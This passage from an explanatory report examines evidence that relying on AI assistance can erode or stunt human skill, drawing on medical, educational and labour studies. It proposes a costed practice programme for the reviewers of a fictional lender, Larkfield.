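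The two periods also differed in other ways. A pause in Poland's screening programme let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced ones didn't fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The overall detection rate also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal after a few unusually good months.

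Three months is a very short time to forget a skill built over an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. Such a change in attention could happen much sooner than forgetting. At Larkfield, reviewers might do poorly on the first day the software is down, even if they still know how to read a bank statement.

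### Learning with AI

Experiments on learners provide stronger evidence, because researchers can randomly assign people to practise with or without AI. In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than those without one, but scored 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that another group, who used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, largely avoided this harm.

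Two newer studies tested adults. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then removed it without warning for the last three. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had software engineers, most of them junior, learn an unfamiliar programming library and take a quiz a few minutes later. The table gives their average scores without AI:

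| Test | Practised with AI | Practised without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people) | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% |
| Programming quiz (52 people) | 50% | 67% |

The second fractions experiment gives better evidence because in the first, Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved too few practice problems, and AI helped some weak participants pass that filter. The smaller gap in the second experiment is still unlikely to be due to chance. But participants earned nothing for right answers, so some of the gap may reflect unwillingness to try. In the first experiment, people who had lost the AI skipped 20 per cent of the final problems, compared with 11 per cent in the other group.

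The programmers didn't save a significant amount of time by using AI. Anthropic, which published the trial, sells coding tools and so had a commercial interest in the opposite result.

How people used the AI seems to matter a lot. In the second fractions experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. InfoQ (2026) reports a similar split among the programmers. Those who asked about concepts scored 65 per cent or more, and those who had the AI write the code scored below 40 per cent. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may just have been keener to learn.

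All these tests came soon after the practice, and most participants were learning something, whereas Larkfield's reviewers already know their job. The results therefore apply more to trainees than to experienced staff.

### Feeling skilled and being skilled

In a 2025 survey, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically, while those who were more confident in themselves reported thinking more critically. The survey did not measure anyone's ability, although it is often cited as evidence that AI weakens critical thinking. People who reported less effort may have thought less or may have had an easier task.

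People are also poor judges of what they have learned. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), some participants played a board game with AI help and others played without it. Those with help did better while they had it. In later rounds without it, they rated their own success more highly than the other group did, but they didn't play reliably better. Among players who had help, those who did best with it tended to do worse alone.

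So Larkfield has to test its reviewers without the software to find out whether they are losing skills. It can't learn this from a staff survey or its ordinary results. In its 600-case test, reviewers were right 80 per cent of the time alone and 84 per cent with the software. If their accuracy without the software fell to 70 per cent, their accuracy with it might hardly change, because they would copy more of its answers.

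### Where the next reviewers will come from

Even if today's reviewers keep their skills, they will retire or change jobs. Credit analysts traditionally learned judgement by working on simple cases and having a senior colleague correct their mistakes. In an opinion piece for Business Today, a KPMG partner in India points out that firms often automate this junior work first, even though they need experienced people to oversee the result.

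The damage from no longer hiring juniors takes time to appear. Suppose a junior at Larkfield needs three years to become a competent reviewer, and one of the five reviewers leaves each year. Larkfield then needs three trainees at any time. If it stops hiring them today, its existing trainees will replace the reviewers who leave over the next three years. After that, it will lose one reviewer a year without a replacement. It could hire from competitors, unless they have also stopped hiring juniors.

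Some evidence suggests that firms are already hiring fewer young people for such work. In an August 2026 update to their study of American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they don't claim that AI is destroying jobs in general.

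AI may not be the only cause of the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. In their original 2025 paper, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors partly answered this objection by controlling for changes that affected a whole firm and showing that the pattern remained when they excluded technology companies. But firms may cut junior jobs first in any downturn. A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which covered 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours up to 2024. Denmark has a different labour market, and the study ended before AI agents were common, so both results could be correct.

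Neither study measures whether young people are learning less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this as a general gap in the evidence. Data on how people use AI at work can show existing skills in use, but not whether the next generation is acquiring them. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning across the economy, which the available data couldn't confirm or rule out.

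### Which remedies have support

Nobody has shown how to prevent skill loss over years of work with AI. Yuichi Mori, one of the colonoscopy researchers, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". However, some remedies have better evidence than others.

**Regular cases without AI.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. She based the idea on what psychologists knew about memory and didn't test it. The experiments with learners support it indirectly, since people who worked without AI learned more. For experienced staff, regularly handling some cases without AI is a reasonable precaution.

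**Deciding first.** A reviewer who records her own decision before she sees the software's gets practice on real work with little extra effort. Barot suggests that advice may sway people partly because they haven't yet formed a view of their own. The experiments on this method measured how people handled advice, usually within one session, so they don't show that the method preserves skill.

**Libraries of past errors** give reviewers experience of mistakes they would otherwise see once a year, but the next mistake may be new. Bainbridge warned that learning to recognise known faults doesn't prepare people for unknown ones, and recommended teaching general strategies. For a lender, one such strategy is to trace every large figure in a summary back to a document, without looking for a particular kind of error.

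**Tools that teach** are the best-supported remedy for trainees, given Bastani's results. In a 2022 experiment by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina, people learned about nutrition when software gave them relevant explanations and left the decision to them, but not when it also recommended an answer. Larkfield's software could likewise point out an unexplained payment and leave the trainee to decide what it means. Buying such a tool isn't enough, though, because the accounting program also had explanations and nobody had a reason to read them.

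KPMG's partner recommends rotating reviewers through periods of hands-on work, which seems sensible, but he offers no evidence that it works. A reviewer who spends two days answering applicants' calls will probably learn things that aren't in the files, but it is unknown whether this makes her better at finding errors.

**Planned apprenticeships.** A trainee can start with simple cases that the software could handle, deciding them alone and comparing her answers with a senior reviewer's. She gets the software's recommendations only after she reaches a set standard without them. The test matters because two trainees can produce equally good work with AI even if only one has learned anything. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, where people can practise with AI. Practice habits that may indicate reliance on AI were associated with slower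 improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters for major competitions that prohibit AI. One explanation is that the competitions select people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice. This is unproven, because the competitors may have been more talented from the start.

### A quarter at Larkfield

Each of the five reviewers has about 360 hours for casework in a quarter, or 1,800 hours for the team. Larkfield could set aside about a tenth of that:

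| Activity | Team hours a quarter |
|---|---|
| Each reviewer decides her 20 practice cases a month from the file alone | 50 |
| The team discusses errors from the library for an hour a month | 15 |
| For one afternoon, everybody processes complete applications with the software switched off | 15 |
| Each reviewer spends two days on appeals, applicants' calls or the model team's work | 60 |
| Reviewers go over the decisions of three trainees, for an hour a week each | 36 |
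| **Total** | **176** |

At Larkfield's usual cost of €12 for ten minutes, this comes to about €12,700 a quarter. Some of that isn't extra, because somebody has to answer the calls and handle the appeals anyway. If Larkfield can't afford the whole programme, it should first shorten the rotation, which takes the most time and has the weakest support.

The practice cases also measure the reviewers' skill. The team completes 300 of them a quarter, so an accuracy of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 4.5 percentage points. For a single reviewer with 60 cases, the margin is about ten points, so Larkfield should wait for a year's results before judging that person's skill. It should keep the difficulty of the cases roughly constant, since an easier set would hide a decline.

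The afternoon without software is meant to show Larkfield's reviewers what they have forgotten while they can still switch the software back on. The accountants discovered what their program had been doing only after it was gone. If nobody at Larkfield remembers how to calculate what a couple with irregular income can afford, the reviewers can turn to the software to see how it does the calculation. As with the seeded errors, the reviewers should work on copies of closed files.

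Managers will want to cancel these sessions in busy months. The accounting firm only encouraged most of its staff to attend training while the program was working, and that wasn't enough. So Larkfield should count the hours as part of reviewers' normal workload and treat a cancelled session as seriously as a missed audit.

### Skills that can go

Some skills are obsolete, and practising them wastes reviewers' time. Few people mind that drivers of automatic cars forget how to change gear by hand. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also notes that people working with AI are often more capable than before, even if some of them would do worse without it. This may seem reason enough for a firm that always has the software to let its reviewers' unaided skills lapse.

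This doesn't settle the question for reviewers, whose job is to notice when the software is wrong. Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that letting go of obsolete skills is necessary, but that losing expertise is a problem if staff remain accountable for work they no longer understand. Larkfield can apply this by asking two questions about each skill. Would anybody notice a serious error in the software's work without it? If the software disappeared tomorrow, could the firm relearn the skill or buy it before customers came to harm?

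Larkfield's staff can safely forget how to work out monthly repayments by hand, because a second program can check the result and any accountant could do the sum the same day. They can also stop typing in figures from payslips, as long as somebody still knows what a payslip should look like. Reading a bank statement for signs of hidden debt is worth keeping, because a summary that misses the debt looks complete, and a new employee would need months to learn what to look for. Knowing how to question an applicant about a gap in her income without making her feel accused is also worth keeping.

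Not everyone needs every skill, but more than one person should have each skill. The accounting firm had only one expert, who resigned just when the others needed help. If only two of Larkfield's reviewers can assess a farmer's accounts, they shouldn't take their holidays in the same week.
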